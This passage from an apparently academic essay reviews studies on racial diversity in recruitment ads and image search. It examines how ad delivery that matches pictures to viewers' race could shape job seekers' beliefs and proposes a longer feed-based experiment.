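Earlier studies had similar results. Perkins, Thomas and Taylor (2000), in *Advertising and recruitment*, varied the racial mix of a group of employees in a job ad. As Avery and colleagues describe it, 196 students saw groups that were 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% Black. The higher the percentage, the more Black students liked the company and felt they would fit in, while white students' reactions did not change. Perkins and colleagues themselves reported mixed support for their hypotheses. Avery (2003), in *Reactions to diversity in recruitment advertising*,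 studied 273 Black and white students and also found that an ad's racial diversity did not affect white viewers.

Reactions can average to zero because positive and negative ones cancel out. *Racial Tolerance and Reactions to Diversity Information in Job Advertisements* describes a survey of 280 white job seekers in which those who were more racially tolerant placed more importance on an employer's diversity. White viewers also notice such pictures. According to *Diversity Cues on Recruitment Websites*, both Black and white viewers spent longer on a recruitment site and remembered more of it when it included signs of racial diversity, though the effects were stronger for Black viewers.

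Image search seems to have similar effects. *An Image of Society* (2021) reports that the proportions of women and people of colour in search results affected people's impressions of an occupation and their sense of belonging in it. Viewers' own race and gender also affected how they responded. The search results underrepresented both groups. Women made up about 42% of the people pictured for an occupation that is 50% women, and people of colour made up about 16% for one that is 22% people of colour.

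Pictures may affect more than attitudes. Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which science textbooks with pictures that went against gender stereotypes improved girls' performance without reducing boys'. However, a textbook differs from an ad because students study it closely and everyone in the class sees the same pages.

On this evidence, congruent skew could help an employer that wants more Black applicants. It sends pictures of Black employees to the people most likely to find them encouraging, and white job seekers lose little encouragement on average when they see fewer of these pictures.

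The same match can be unwelcome when the job is already stereotyped. If Black users mostly see Black janitors, they may infer that this is the kind of work open to them. Seeing someone similar probably broadens or narrows a person's ambitions depending on the job, but the recruitment studies can't confirm this because they used a consulting firm and general company ads.

### From experiments to ads in a feed

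None of these studies measured people's beliefs after a platform showed them a skewed set of ads. Applying their results to congruent skew requires several assumptions, and conditions on a social network differ from those in the studies in ways that could make the effects smaller.

The experiments made participants pay attention, because they had to look at eight ads in a row, or search for a picture and upload it, and then answer questions. On Facebook, an ad for logging jobs may appear once between posts from friends, and the user may scroll past it. The percentages in the lumber example also describe groups, not individuals. A white user who gets one lumber ad sees one man, who may be Black or white, and one picture is a much weaker basis for an estimate than eight.

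People may also discount the pictures they see because they know that companies choose flattering ones. Kaplan and colleagues note that companies often signal support for diversity in their advertising even when they are poorly suited to keeping minority employees. *Show Don't Tell* (2020), a paper on "diversity dishonesty", argues that ethnic minorities may doubt an organisation's sincerity when it talks about diversity more than it demonstrates it.

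Delivery could create such a gap even if the employer were honest. In the earlier example, a fifth of the company's loggers were Black, as were a fifth of those in its ads, but Black users saw a Black logger a third of the time. A Black applicant who got the job might conclude that the company had exaggerated how many of its loggers were Black. The company could truthfully reply that its pictures matched its workforce, and neither side would know that the delivery system had caused the difference.

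A picture may still appeal to job seekers who doubt the employer's sincerity, and could make it easier for them to imagine working there. In the brochure experiment, how attractive people found the firm correlated at 0.50 with how similar they felt to the employee pictured, but at only 0.07 with how much they thought the firm valued diversity.

To discount unbalanced pictures, people also have to notice the imbalance. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice gender bias in search results, so the people whose beliefs the pictures reinforce may be the least likely to correct for it. Even attentive users have little chance of noticing the skew in ads.

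### Separate pictures of the same workforce

White users' beliefs about who does a job can affect other people, even though the recruitment studies suggest that white users' own interest in an employer barely depends on who appears in its ads. They include managers who choose between applicants and colleagues who decide how to treat a new employee. In the experiment with unfamiliar jobs, people tended to hire the kind of person they had seen in the pictures. If that is also true of race, encouraging Black loggers to apply would achieve less when the people assessing them have mostly seen pictures of white loggers.

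White users still see some change under congruent skew. If the lumber company had switched from picturing only white men to an even mix, the share of Black men in the ads white users see would have risen from 0% to 38%, compared with 50% under even delivery. The skew therefore removes about a quarter of the change for white users, while Black users see a third more change than they would under even delivery.

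A closer match between viewers and the people pictured would further reduce the ads' effect on beliefs about who does a job. If a platform chose or generated a picture to resemble each viewer, white users would see white loggers, and the company's ads would do nothing to change their idea of a logger.

Image search results already differ in a similar way between countries. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries. In Hungary and Turkey, about 90% of the people in the results were men, whereas in Iceland and Finland the split was about even. Men tended to make up a larger share in countries with more gender inequality. People searching in one country would see no sign that the results were different in another. The correlation can't show whether the pictures contribute to inequality or only reflect it.

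The divergence between Black and white users may matter little. By the rough calculation above, one set of job ads would leave their estimates only a point or two apart, and most people also learn about occupations from work, friends and television. Hiring managers know their own staff better than they could from any ad. The divergence is more concerning if it is repeated, because the same match could occur in ads for thousands of employers over many years, and people can't correct for something they don't know about. Existing experiments don't show whether the divergence matters, because they tested brief exposure and, with the partial exception of the three-day check, immediate effects.

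A better test would separate the viewer's race from the mix of pictures. Researchers could build an imitation social media feed and randomly assign both Black and white participants to see job ads in which either 66% or 38% of the people are Black. They could repeat this over several weeks, then ask participants a month later what they believe about the workforce and whether they would apply. Comparing the two mixes within each group would show whether the pictures change beliefs, and whether Black and white viewers respond differently to the same pictures.

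If people's estimates typically vary by about 20 percentage points, such a test would need roughly 1,600 participants for each mix to reliably detect a difference of 2 points, compared with the 200 per condition that AlDahoul and colleagues recruited.
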